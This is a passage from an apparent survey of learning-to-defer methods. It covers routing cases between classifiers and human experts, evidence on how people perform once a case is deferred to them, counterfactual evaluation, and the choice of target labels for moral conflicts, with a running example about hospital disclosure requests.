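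The workers' accuracy averaged 77% but ranged from 38% to 98%. For most workers, it also differed by dialect. Ninety-two were less accurate on posts in African-American English (AAE) than on other posts, by an average of 8.5 percentage points, while 75 were more accurate on them, by an average of 7.1 points. A system with data on these differences should have been able to use them to choose among the workers.

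Keswani and colleagues' method can consult a committee instead of a single person. For each post, the rejector gives every party, including the classifier, a weight between 0 and 1. The system labels the post offensive if the parties that called it offensive have a total weight above 0.5. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so one party with a weight of 0.6 can get a post labeled offensive even if all the others disagree and have a greater total weight. Training raises the weights of parties that correctly call a post offensive and lowers the weights of those that wrongly do so.

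The system was right on 85% of posts, compared with 78% for the classifier alone. But a plain majority vote among all the workers who had labelled a post was right on about 87%, so it isn't clear that learning whom to trust had any benefit over asking everyone. Accuracy also rose less on AAE posts (from 80% to 83%) than on the rest (from 76% to 87%), which turned a four-point gap in favour of AAE into a four-point gap against it. Two versions of the training meant to treat the groups more equally didn't narrow the gap.

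Picking out a few good people worked worse. When the system drew a limited committee, choosing people with probability proportional to their weights, it needed about 60 members to match the classifier alone. Only about ten people had labelled each post, so most members of such a committee had no recorded answer for it.

The same method did much better with simulated specialists. In one test, the cases formed three clusters. A linear classifier could handle one cluster, and each of two simulated people was perfect on one of the others and guessed elsewhere. The system was right on every test case, or on 91% when it could use only the classifier or one person per case. A crowdsourcing method that gives each person a single reliability score was right on 67%, no better than the classifier. Routing can therefore improve accuracy a lot when people have sharply different specialities and the system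 has enough data to find them. The crowdworkers had labelled only 50 to 100 posts each, and Keswani and colleagues take the gap between the simulated and real results as partial evidence that this was too few.

### Whether everyone has to answer every case

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, object that learning to defer requires an answer from every person on every training case. In online fraud detection, for example, a model screens thousands of purchases a day, and human analysts review only the most difficult ones, perhaps 5%. The analysts can't also review the many thousands of purchases needed to train a deferral system. Each analyst would also have to repeat the others' work, so a team of ten would get through only a tenth as many deferred purchases as it would by dividing them up.

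An engineer could train a model to fill in the missing answers, as Mozannar and Sontag did with photographs. Leitão and colleagues reply that this can fail when the recorded cases aren't a random sample. Analysts see the purchases on which the existing model is least confident, and their accuracy on those may not predict their accuracy on the rest. A running deferral system creates the same problem because it collects human answers only on the cases it hands over, so an engineer can't simply retrain it on its own records.

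The crowdworker study shows that the requirement isn't absolute, since it trained a system with about ten of a possible 170 answers per post. But no earlier deferral system had chosen which posts those workers saw, so the study didn't test the harder part of the objection.

### Few recorded decisions and new people

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, fill in missing answers using as few as 20 recorded decisions per person. A single network, shared across everyone, takes a short record of one person's past cases, with her answers and the correct answers, and produces a numerical summary of her strengths. It then uses this summary to predict whether she would be right on a new case. If so, the engineer fills in the correct label as her answer, and otherwise a random wrong label. The engineer then trains the deferral system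 on the completed data.

The network also learns from images she never labelled. When it predicts with at least 95% confidence how she would answer on a slightly altered copy of an image, it is trained to predict the same answer on a heavily distorted copy.

The summary lets the system defer to someone who took no part in training. Tailor and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as learning to defer to a population. The "defer" score becomes $g_\perp(x,\psi)$, where $\psi$ is the summary of whoever is available, so the rejector can treat two people differently on the same case. A new privacy officer could answer 50 old requests on her first day, and the system could start routing requests to her without retraining.

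Ramgolam and colleagues tested their version with ten simulated people, five of whom weren't included in training. Each person always classified eight of CIFAR-10's ten kinds of photograph correctly and the other two incorrectly. With 100 recorded decisions per person, system accuracy was about 89%, compared with 76.3% for a deliberately weak classifier alone. A system that pooled everyone's answers but had no information about individuals reached 85.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using people's answers, and about three percentage points came from information about each person.

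Tailoring the system to the individual mattered more when the people were less accurate. With people who recognised only five kinds of photograph, the personalised system beat the classifier by 4.9 points, while the pooled system fell 3.8 points below it. With people who recognised only two kinds, both systems did worse than the classifier alone, the personalised one by 3.6 points and the pooled one by 11.8.

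These simulated people suit the method unusually well. Ramgolam and colleagues say that it needs a clean initial record, in which a person is consistently right or consistently wrong on any given type of case. The hospital's ethicist wouldn't have such a record, because she is right on four out of five requests like Case C. The initial records also contained equal numbers of each kind of photograph, which the records of a working deferral system wouldn't. Because the five new people were simulated in the same way as the others, the test doesn't show how the method handles someone whose strengths follow a different pattern.

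### Choosing whom to ask during training

Instead of filling in answers, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, ask fewer questions. Their algorithm works through training cases whose target labels it already has, and puts each case to at most one person. It begins with a large set of candidate rejectors and takes three steps with each case:

1. It picks one person at random, with equal chances for everyone.
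2. It decides by a weighted coin toss whether to ask her. The chance is high if the remaining candidates disagree a lot about sending her this case, and zero if they all agree.
3. It records whether she was right, and drops any candidates that are now clearly worse than the best one.

The algorithm then weights the answers to correct for its uneven questioning. Suppose the ethicist has a 0.5 chance of being picked and then a 0.4 chance of being asked. Her combined chance is 0.2, so each answer she gives counts five times, to make up for the similar cases on which she wasn't asked. This makes the estimated loss right on average even though the questions aren't a random sample. The correction is possible because the algorithm sets the chances itself. It wouldn't work on a fraud team's old records if the analysts had no chance of seeing the easy purchases.

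The number of questions needed for $T$ training cases grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, compared with $n_e T$ for asking everyone about every case. The proof assumes that some rejector has zero loss and that at least one party is right on every case. In tests on ten public datasets, the algorithm matched the accuracy of full questioning with fewer than 40% as many questions. The saving is larger with bigger teams. For example, a dataset of 26 letters had 26 simulated people, so asking at most one person per case uses at most 1/26 of the full number.

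All the people in these tests were simulated, and each was always right on one class and guessed on the rest. DeSalvo and colleagues gave them clearly defined expertise, which makes it easy to find out who is good at what.

### Limited working hours and queues

If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, the deferral rule would send that analyst every case, because it treats each case separately. Leitão and colleagues point out that this analyst should instead get the cases the others are most likely to get wrong.

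For example, suppose the ethicist has time for only one of the hospital's requests, and ignore her fee. She is more likely to be right on Case B (0.85) than on Case C (0.80). But her chance of error is 0.15 lower than the model's on B and 0.20 lower than the officer's on C. So she should take C and leave B to the model, which gives 0.53 expected errors over the three cases instead of 0.58. The system has to consider the requests together to find this assignment.

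*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to control the total amount of human work. The system can use the model alone, hand the case to one person, or combine one person's answer with the model's. The engineer sets a target for coverage, the share of cases the model handles. Training adds a penalty when coverage falls below the target, and the penalty grows as training goes on. In earlier methods, the engineer adjusted coverage indirectly through a cost setting, and small changes to it could make coverage drop to 0% or jump to 100%.

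They compared their method with five others, partly on recorded answers from real annotators. They measured system accuracy, in percent, averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Data | People | Best other method | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang (medical images) | 3 pathologists | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 3 annotators per image | 90.1 | 91.5 |
| MiceBone | 8 annotators | 82.5 | 85.3 |
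| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3 simulated specialists | 81.2 | 88.9 |
| HAM10000 (skin images) | 2 simulated specialists | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 simulated specialists | 92.7 | 93.6 |

With real annotators, the method gained between one and three points over the next best method. It's unclear how much of that gain comes from choosing the right person, because the method also combines answers. The researchers had no independent target labels for training either, so they built target labels partly from the annotators' own answers. On MiceBone they used only the 8 of 79 annotators who had labelled the whole dataset, which again avoids the problem of missing answers.

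The limit applies to the whole team, not to each person. One of the three pathologists was 99% accurate and the others 88% and 91%, and the method could send all the deferred images to the first. In a 2024 paper, Alves, Leitão and colleagues describe a method that assigns cases within a limit for each person, using estimates of each person's error rate from past data.

Even a team with enough hours in total can fall behind when many cases arrive together. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a queueing problem. A language model answers questions with a stated level of confidence, and the system either accepts the answer or queues the question for human review. Besides any review fee, there is a charge for each period a question waits. The system defers if the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the full cost of adding one more question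 to the queue.

The backlog can change whether the hospital should defer a request. Suppose a review adds 0.10 to the loss, each hour of waiting adds 0.01, and the staff finish one request every two hours on average. Deferring a request when the queue is empty means a two-hour wait and a loss of 0.12. With eight requests ahead of it, the wait is 18 hours and the loss is 0.28. With ten ahead, the wait is 22 hours and the loss is 0.32. The model's expected error on Case B is 0.30, so the hospital should defer that request in the first two situations and let the model answer in the third. The true loss from deferring is somewhat higher, because each new request also delays later ones.

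The system has to learn how reliable the model is at each level of confidence, but it gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the question and a human completes the review. If early results make the model look better than it is, the system accepts the model's answers and gets no reviews that would correct the overestimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy that rises as reviews come in, so the system defers more at first and less once there is evidence that the model is reliable. They tested the method with a language model on mathematical and medical questions, and found that taking the queue into account mattered when a review took longer than the time between new questions.

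Their method, however, assumes one pool of experts who are always right, so it would offer no basis for choosing the ethicist over the privacy officer.

### A roster that changes

Dang and colleagues let the list of available people change from case to case. The system sees each case and who is on duty, then either answers itself or defers to one of those people. It receives feedback only on whether the chosen answer was right and, if a person gave it, what consulting that person cost. If the classifier was wrong on a question with many possible answers, the feedback doesn't include the correct one. This is much closer to what a working deferral system can observe than a complete table of everyone's answers.

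To learn about options it rarely uses, the system occasionally picks one at random. It weights each observation by the inverse of the probability of making it, as in DeSalvo and colleagues' method. Dang and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about the class of rules, that after $T$ cases the system's total cost exceeds that of the best fixed linear rule by at most a multiple of $T^{2/3}$. The bound on the average excess per case therefore shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. The bound also grows in proportion to $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of possible answers and people, so four times as many options make it eight times larger.

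Random choices are a serious drawback for a hospital. If the system picks at random in 5% of cases, and the options are "withhold", "disclose", the officer and the ethicist, then one request in 80 gets "disclose" by chance. A good long-run average would not help a patient whose diagnosis reached an employer this way. The hospital could restrict the random choices to people, but then it would learn nothing about the model's answers on requests that the system always defers.

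### How much of the objection remains

These methods overcome the literal objection that everyone has to answer every training case. An engineer can now train a system with one answer per case or with a few dozen per person. The objection is stronger when an earlier system has already made the records one-sided by sending some kinds of cases only to certain people. Weighting corrects this only if every relevant person had some known chance of receiving each kind of case. A hospital that has always sent threats to the ethicist has no evidence of how well the officer would handle them, and no training method can supply it.

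The tests are also weaker than the theory. Most of them used simulated people, whose specialities were clear by design.

| Method | Obstacle | People in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | Many people, most answers missing | 170 real crowdworkers; also simulated people |
| Ramgolam and colleagues | Few recorded decisions, new people | 10 simulated people |
| DeSalvo and colleagues | Limited budget for questions | 2 to 26 simulated people |
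| Zhang and colleagues | Limited total human work | Real annotators on three datasets; simulated people on three |
| Saketos and colleagues | Queues | A pool assumed to be always right |

The real answers in the first and fourth rows came from existing records, so none of the people who gave them had received a case because a system judged them the best person for it.

### Learning who is good at rare moral-rule conflicts

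Moral-rule conflicts make the shortage of data much worse. If one request in a hundred is a conflict, a person with 100 recorded decisions has seen one on average. Her overall accuracy then depends almost entirely on how she handles ordinary requests, and the officer and the ethicist handle those equally well.

On requests like Case C, the officer is right 60% of the time and the ethicist 80%. By a standard calculation, each of them would have to answer about 80 such requests to give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one request arrived each month and both answered it, this would take almost seven years, by which time the law and the staff would probably have changed. Detecting the officer's smaller advantage over the model, 60% to 55%, would take about 1,500 requests.

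The hospital could speed this up by having its staff judge old or invented conflicts. It could choose these conflicts the way DeSalvo and colleagues do, by asking each person about the cases that would best separate the remaining candidate rejectors. But people may judge an invented threat differently from a real one, where a mistake could get someone hurt.

A system could also learn about rare conflicts from more common ones if the recorded features describe what the conflicts share, such as which rule is at stake, what the rule recommends and who could be harmed. Without those features, the rejector may not distinguish a request like Case C from any other urgent letter. A summary of each person's past decisions might also help, if people who are good at common conflicts are also good at rare ones. None of the tests above involved moral decisions, so they provide no evidence either way.

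The hospital could randomly assign some new conflicts to people it considers qualified and record each person's chance of being selected. This would keep its records from becoming one-sided without leaving any disclosure to chance.

All of this depends on knowing afterward who was right. Leitão and colleagues point out that in fraud detection, no one learns whether a declined purchase was fraudulent. Similarly, if the ethicist discloses a threat and nothing happens, the warning may have prevented an attack, or there may never have been a danger. Training a routing model on such a request requires a label that doesn't simply repeat the judgment of one of the people the model is comparing.

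## How deferral performs with real people

Researchers who test deferral on recorded human answers assume that people would answer the same way if a system handed them the cases. The deferral rule already accounts for those cases being harder than average. But people may answer a case differently because a system handed it to them, and answers recorded without the system don't include that effect.

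### Telling people that the model deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) looked for this change in behaviour using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether a photograph contained an animal. Their system kept an AI model fixed and deferred when the model's score fell in a range where past volunteers had been more accurate. On past records, the model was right on 97.2% of photographs and a single volunteer on 96.1%, and deferring 1% of photographs was projected to be more accurate than either alone.

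They then paid 198 people online to judge 80 deferred photographs each. The model was right on exactly half of these. Each participant judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions, which differed in whether a message mentioned the deferral and whether it gave the model's prediction. The table shows how often participants were right. (The figures in the last column follow from averages in the paper.)

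| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred helped them, perhaps because they concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult. Showing them the model's prediction hurt their performance. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong.

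The gap between 96% and about 60% is a poor measure of the effect of deferral, because the photographs were unusually hard and the participants weren't the volunteers who had produced the records. A more serious problem is that people and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. When participants couldn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about chance. In the full test set, the model was right on 57.7% of deferred photographs. Participants would have been right on roughly 60% of that mix, so deferring to them would have improved accuracy very little.

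### When the model abstains on part of a case

A system may answer some questions about a patient and leave the rest to a doctor. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied this with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician reviewed nine online cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinician decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

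Clinicians worked through the first three cases without AI. For the other six, they were randomly shown either all of an AI model's predictions or the predictions with those likely to be wrong replaced by the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold a prediction. False positives here are unnecessary treatments, and false negatives are missed treatments.

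| | Correct decisions | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown (about 90% of them wrong) | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Message that the model defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians who saw the deferral message missed as many necessary treatments as those who saw the predictions. The rise in the false-negative rate from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the fall in correct decisions from 62% to 55% was not.

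Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although before starting they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Or the remaining predictions may have drawn their attention to other conditions. The false-negative rate rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, compared with 2 points among those who had. Those who had used one were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

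Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses, rather than a trained rejector, to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld the wrong ones, plus a few correct ones to make the system less perfect. This separates the clinicians' reaction from the quality of the rejector, but it also makes the system abstain much more accurately than a real one would. All the clinicians saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference from that baseline, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two AI groups.

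Mentioning the deferral helped in the experiment with photographs but seems to have led clinicians to undertreat in the other. The system handed over a whole question in the photograph experiment, whereas the clinicians saw a partly completed set of answers. A hospital's assistant that settles part of a request and passes on the rest would be closer to the experiment with clinicians.

### Letting the AI delegate

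In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging result. In their experiment with 196 participants, delegation by an AI model improved both performance and satisfaction with the task, whether or not people knew that an AI was choosing their cases. Hemmer and colleagues attribute these improvements to self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do the task well. But delegation also changes which cases people receive, so better performance doesn't by itself show that anyone would do better on the same case.

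People seem to be worse than software at deciding who should take a case. In experiments by Gupta (2019) and co-authors, people and an AI together could outperform the AI alone, but only when the AI delegated to the people. People who delegated to the AI tried to follow the strategy they had been given but didn't know their own abilities well enough to apply it well. A study of chest X-rays, *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, found a similar pattern. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI read first and passed uncertain cases to a physician, and 82.4% when the physician read first and passed uncertain cases to the AI. The AI alone reached 84.7%, and the figures are uncertain enough that the advantage of having the AI read first over using it alone may be due to chance.

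### Deferral on recorded hospital readings

The largest clinical tests use recorded readings. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a system that works with a finished diagnostic model. CoDoC trains on the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each past case. It estimates whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each score, and defers in the ranges where the clinicians do better. CoDoC is therefore a form of post-hoc learning to defer, but its rejector uses only the confidence score instead of the whole image.

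In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity is the share of cancers detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are cleared.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
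| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Compared with the usual two readers, the first setting would have found about 14 more of the 414 cancers but caused 10 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The second would have found about as many cancers as the two readers, caused 8 fewer false alarms per 1,000, and cut the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7.

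Deferral also did better in a US test with a different AI model. Specificity rose from 84.5% for radiologists to 90.9% with no loss of sensitivity, although the test set contained only about 30 cancers. For tuberculosis, the team tested CoDoC with five commercial AI products on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It improved specificity over three of the products by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but didn't improve on the two strongest. A more flexible version barely helped those two, even when the researchers fitted its deferral rule to the test answers. A rejector that uses only the AI's confidence score can't improve on the AI if the AI is at least as good as the radiologists at every score.

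Other studies suggest similar reductions in human work. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* reports on a retrospective study of nearly 1.2 million German mammograms, which found that combining AI with radiologists could improve accuracy and reduce workload. A system for staging liver fibrosis from CT scans, described in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by between 73.7% and 92.0% on its test sets.

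The CoDoC tests used readings that radiologists had already made, in their ordinary work or for another study, so none of the radiologists received a case from CoDoC. The researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if the system had used those readings. Google DeepMind (2023) therefore calls the medical setting "hypothetical", and Dvijotham and colleagues say that measuring the real gains would take prospective studies, which follow cases as they arrive. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) mentions applications that have gone further, including a deferral system for scoring stages of sleep and a pilot in which a language model classifies disorders. But Jabbour and colleagues point out that most evaluations of selective prediction still combine old human answers with a model's answers.

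### The answer nobody recorded

Measuring a system's benefit presents a new difficulty once it is running. If the privacy officer answers a request, the hospital learns whether she was right but may have no record of what the classifier would have answered, and if the classifier answers, nobody knows what she would have done. The effect of deferring a case is the difference between the outcome when she answers and the outcome when the classifier does, and one of these is always a counterfactual, meaning it didn't happen.

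Palomba and colleagues estimate the effect of deferral as a medical researcher would estimate the effect of a treatment. For each case, $T(1)$ is 1 if the human would be right and 0 if wrong, and $T(0)$ is defined the same way for the classifier. The effect of deferring the case is $T(1)-T(0)$.

The easiest solution is to run the classifier on the handed-over cases too, without using or showing its answers. The average effect on those cases is then

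$$\tau_{ATD}=\mathbb{E}\big[T(1)-T(0)\mid r(x)=1\big],$$

which is the human's accuracy on them minus the classifier's. Suppose the hospital's system hands over 200 of 1,000 requests. The officer gets 150 right, and the classifier's unused answers would have been right on 120. Deferring raises accuracy by 15 percentage points on the requests it affects. Since these are a fifth of the total, system accuracy rises by 3 points.

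System accuracy alone can hide how much deferral improves accuracy on the deferred cases. On hate-speech posts with recorded human labels, Palomba and colleagues found that handing every post to the human raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points over the classifier. When the system handed over only the 10% of posts best suited to the human, accuracy on those posts rose by 29.5 points, which adds about 3 points to system accuracy.

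The same method can estimate the effect of deferral for separate groups. On chest X-rays, with a fifth of cases handed over, deferral raised accuracy by 26.2 points for men. The estimates for women were smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that deferral benefits men but not women. That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant result doesn't show that the benefit is zero.

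### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Sometimes the classifier's answers to handed-over cases are unavailable, for example because a company won't release them to an auditor. The hospital then can't simply compare the officer's accuracy with the classifier's. If she is right on 75% of the requests she receives and the classifier is right on 92% of those it keeps, her accuracy may be lower because she gets the harder requests.

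Palomba and colleagues instead use a regression discontinuity design, a method that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Most rejectors compute a score for each case and hand it over if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the hospital's threshold is 0.50. A request with a score of 0.49 stays with the classifier and one with 0.51 goes to the officer, although the two are probably about equally difficult. If the classifier is right on 66% of requests just below the threshold and the officer on 74% of those just above it, deferring gains about 8 points there. In practice, an analyst fits a trend line to each side and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold:

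$$\tau_{RD}=\mathbb{E}\big[T(1)-T(0)\mid k(x)=\bar\kappa\big],$$

where $k(x)$ is the score and $\bar\kappa$ is the threshold.

A gain of 8 points at the threshold means the system is keeping some requests the officer would handle better, so the hospital should lower the threshold. If the effect is negative, the hospital should raise it. If each consultation has a fee, the best threshold is the one where the gain equals the fee. The estimate applies only near the threshold and doesn't show how well the officer would do on the easy requests that the classifier keeps.

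The method assumes that neither party's expected accuracy would jump at the threshold for some other reason. An analyst can sometimes find evidence against this assumption but can't prove that it holds. The estimate also needs many cases close to the threshold. On the four real datasets that Palomba and colleagues tested, most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

Like the deferral rule, their framework assumes that handing over one case doesn't change the outcome of another. That assumption fails if a heavier workload makes the officer less careful. The 8-point gain would then hold under the current arrangement but might disappear once a lower threshold sends her twice as many requests.

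### When the decision determines the record

A medical decision, like the decision to decline a purchase in fraud detection, can determine whether anyone learns the right answer. In the US mammography data above, a woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy within 120 days confirmed it. Of 14,148 examinations, 13,780 came from women who had no biopsy. Doctors usually order a biopsy because something looks suspicious, so a cancer that the radiologist missed would probably appear in the data as a healthy result. If the AI flagged that cancer, the flag would count as a false alarm.

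This may partly explain why the US radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.7%, while first readers in Britain, where the follow-up lasted 39 months, had only 62.7%. Records of this kind overstate the accuracy of whoever made the original decisions. A rejector trained on them would learn to defer to that person too often, and testing it on more records from the same source wouldn't reveal the mistake.

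### Why an old record can stop applying

Even an accurate record of a person's performance describes her only under the conditions she worked in at the time. With CoDoC, British radiologists would read a third as many mammograms, and the AI would already have dealt with many of the clear ones. The radiologists would also know that the system had left each remaining scan to a human. Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC also helped readers whose records it hadn't trained on, improving sensitivity, specificity or both for every one of them. This is good evidence that the method can still work when staff change, but those readers had also worked under the old conditions.

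A small change in human accuracy can reverse a deferral decision. On requests like Case C, the officer's record suggests she has a 60% chance of being right, compared with 55% for the classifier. If knowing that the system had deferred lowered her accuracy by 7 percentage points, the size of the fall among the clinicians, she would be right only 53% of the time, and the classifier should keep the request. If it raised her accuracy by 3.5 points, as with the photographs, deferring to her would help more than her record suggests. Both figures come from other tasks, so the hospital would have to measure the effect on its own staff.

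### Monitoring and retraining

Punzi and colleagues note that people overseeing a model commonly watch for changes in the incoming data and in the model's performance, both overall and on particular subsets. A deferral system needs the same checks on the people it defers to. The hospital could compare how often the officer is right on each kind of handed-over request with how often the rejector predicted she would be. This takes time, because by a standard calculation, detecting a fall in her accuracy from an expected 62% to 55% requires about 380 handed-over cases with known answers.

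If the predictions are too high, an engineer can retrain the rejector on answers the officer gave after a handover. The hospital should also send her a small random share of the other requests, with the same message, so that these records don't become one-sided. A simple rejector can be retrained on few cases. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC improved on both the AI and the clinicians at a new site after tuning on 40 local cases. But each new rejector changes the officer's mix of cases again, so the checks have to continue.

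Changing what the officer is told may be easier than changing the rejector. The hospital could randomly vary whether she learns that the system deferred, and compare her accuracy on similar requests. It could also hide the classifier's answer from her, which helped with the photographs. Or it could train staff to treat a deferral as no evidence either way, as Jabbour and colleagues suggest for clinicians.

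No one in these studies had to resolve a moral conflict. The closest example is the hate-speech data, but there people labelled posts and didn't decide what anyone ought to do. Answers in the medical studies could also be checked against biopsies, laboratory tests or the judgment of several physicians, while the hospital has no such check on a decision about disclosure.

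## What counts as the right answer in a moral conflict

Every calculation about the hospital so far has assumed that its target labels are correct. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, say that choices about who should receive a scarce organ often have no single objectively correct answer. This is disputable, because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. But training requires a recorded label either way, so the hospital must choose whose verdict, or which event, counts as correct.

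### How the label decides who gets the case

This example replaces the earlier probabilities for Case C. It assumes that 60% of people would withhold the diagnosis and 40% would disclose it, that the ethicist would disclose it, and that consulting her is free. The table shows how often she and the best possible model would be right under three target labels.

| Target label | Ethicist ("disclose") | Best model | Who answers |
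|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's verdict | 0 | 1 ("withhold") | Model |
| The ethicist's verdict | 1 | 1 at most ("disclose") | Ethicist |
| The verdict of a randomly chosen person | 0.4 | 0.6 ("withhold") | Model |

The ethicist gives the same answer for the same reasons in every row. If the label is the majority's verdict, she is always wrong and the system never sends her a request like Case C, whereas it sends her all of them if the label is her own verdict, which makes her always right. The consistency theorems can't be used to choose a row, because they take the label as given.

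In practice, a hospital would get the third label by having one randomly chosen employee judge each old request. A typical person matches this label less often than the model does. Someone who withholds with probability 0.6 and discloses with probability 0.4 matches a label given by another such person with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that always answers "withhold" matches it with probability 0.6, so the deferral rule would never send Case C to an ordinary member of the public.

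What the labelers knew also matters. Suppose the ethicist calls the person who sent the request and learns that the threat is serious. If the labelers read only the summary that the classifier sees, what she learned doesn't help her match their verdicts. The earlier proof that a human can't beat an ideal classifier without extra information then applies to her too, even though she has some. Calls like this may even lower her score, because she will disagree with the labels whenever the summary was misleading. What she learns can raise her score only if the labelers knew it too.

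### Majority votes

Majority vote is the most common way to turn several people's answers into one label, according to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023). The label records what most of the people asked would do but not how many of them agreed, so a request that splits people 51 to 49 gets the same kind of label as one on which 99 out of 100 agree.

Using the majority's verdict as the label also counts every dissenter as mistaken. Dickerson and colleagues analyzed people's answers to 14 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, and found that 17.31% went against the majority. The average participant is therefore scored as right about 83% of the time, while a model that has learned the majority's choices is scored as right every time. Deferring to a person would not improve the measured accuracy of a system trained on these labels.

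The result also depends on who takes part, because a majority of patients might disagree with a majority of surgeons. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes a way to turn survey answers into priorities for an algorithm that matches patients with donors. It doesn't recommend using the resulting priorities in a real exchange, and it calls for input from representatives of patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

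### A panel of specialists

A hospital could have three ethicists judge its old requests and use their majority verdict. This would measure what trained people conclude with time to study a case, but specialists also disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they judged. Ethicists may agree even less often, because checking the facts may not settle a moral conflict.

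The panel can also distort the comparison between people if one of them sits on it. Suppose the hospital's ethicist is one of three members, and the other two each agree with her half the time, by chance. The majority goes against her only when both of them disagree with her, which happens a quarter of the time. She scores 0.75, while an equally good ethicist who isn't on the panel scores 0.50. The hospital could avoid this by leaving her off the panel, but it would still have to decide who qualifies as a specialist in moral questions, which a later section discusses.

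### What happened afterward

A later event, such as an attack on the person under threat, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the decision can determine whether anyone observes the event, as with declined purchases and missing biopsies. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that if people always decide a kind of case the same way, an algorithm may never get the outcomes it needs to learn about those cases without further assumptions. For example, a hospital that always refuses employers' requests has no record of what happens after it grants one.

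One way to fill in missing outcomes is to use the experts' judgment where they consistently agree. That is reasonable for employers' requests, but in a moral conflict the experts may not agree.

Even a complete record of outcomes would be the wrong standard for judging whether to disclose. Suppose one in ten threats like the one in Case C would lead to an attack, and a 10% risk is enough to justify a warning. If the label is "disclose" only when an attack would have followed, disclosing counts as an error nine times out of ten, although it was the right decision each time. The outcome shows whether the danger was real, but the hospital also needs to know how much danger justifies breaking a patient's confidence.

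Leitão and colleagues describe a method by Gao and others that replaces labels with rewards. In fraud detection, declining a purchase earns nothing, accepting a legitimate one earns money and accepting a fraudulent one loses money. A hospital using this method would have to answer the moral question before training began, by assigning one number to a breach of confidentiality and another to an injury that a warning could have prevented.

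### Verdicts after appeal or reflection

A hospital might trust a verdict more if it had survived an appeal, but people appeal only decisions they know about. A relative refused information in Case B can complain, whereas a person the hospital fails to warn in Case C may never learn that there was a decision. Appeals would therefore correct some kinds of mistakes in the labels much more often than others.

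The hospital could apply reflection to every case by asking people to think again before it records their verdicts. The closest evidence on whether this produces a settled answer comes from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. For each repeated pair, they measured stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they picked more often, so the lowest possible value is 50%.

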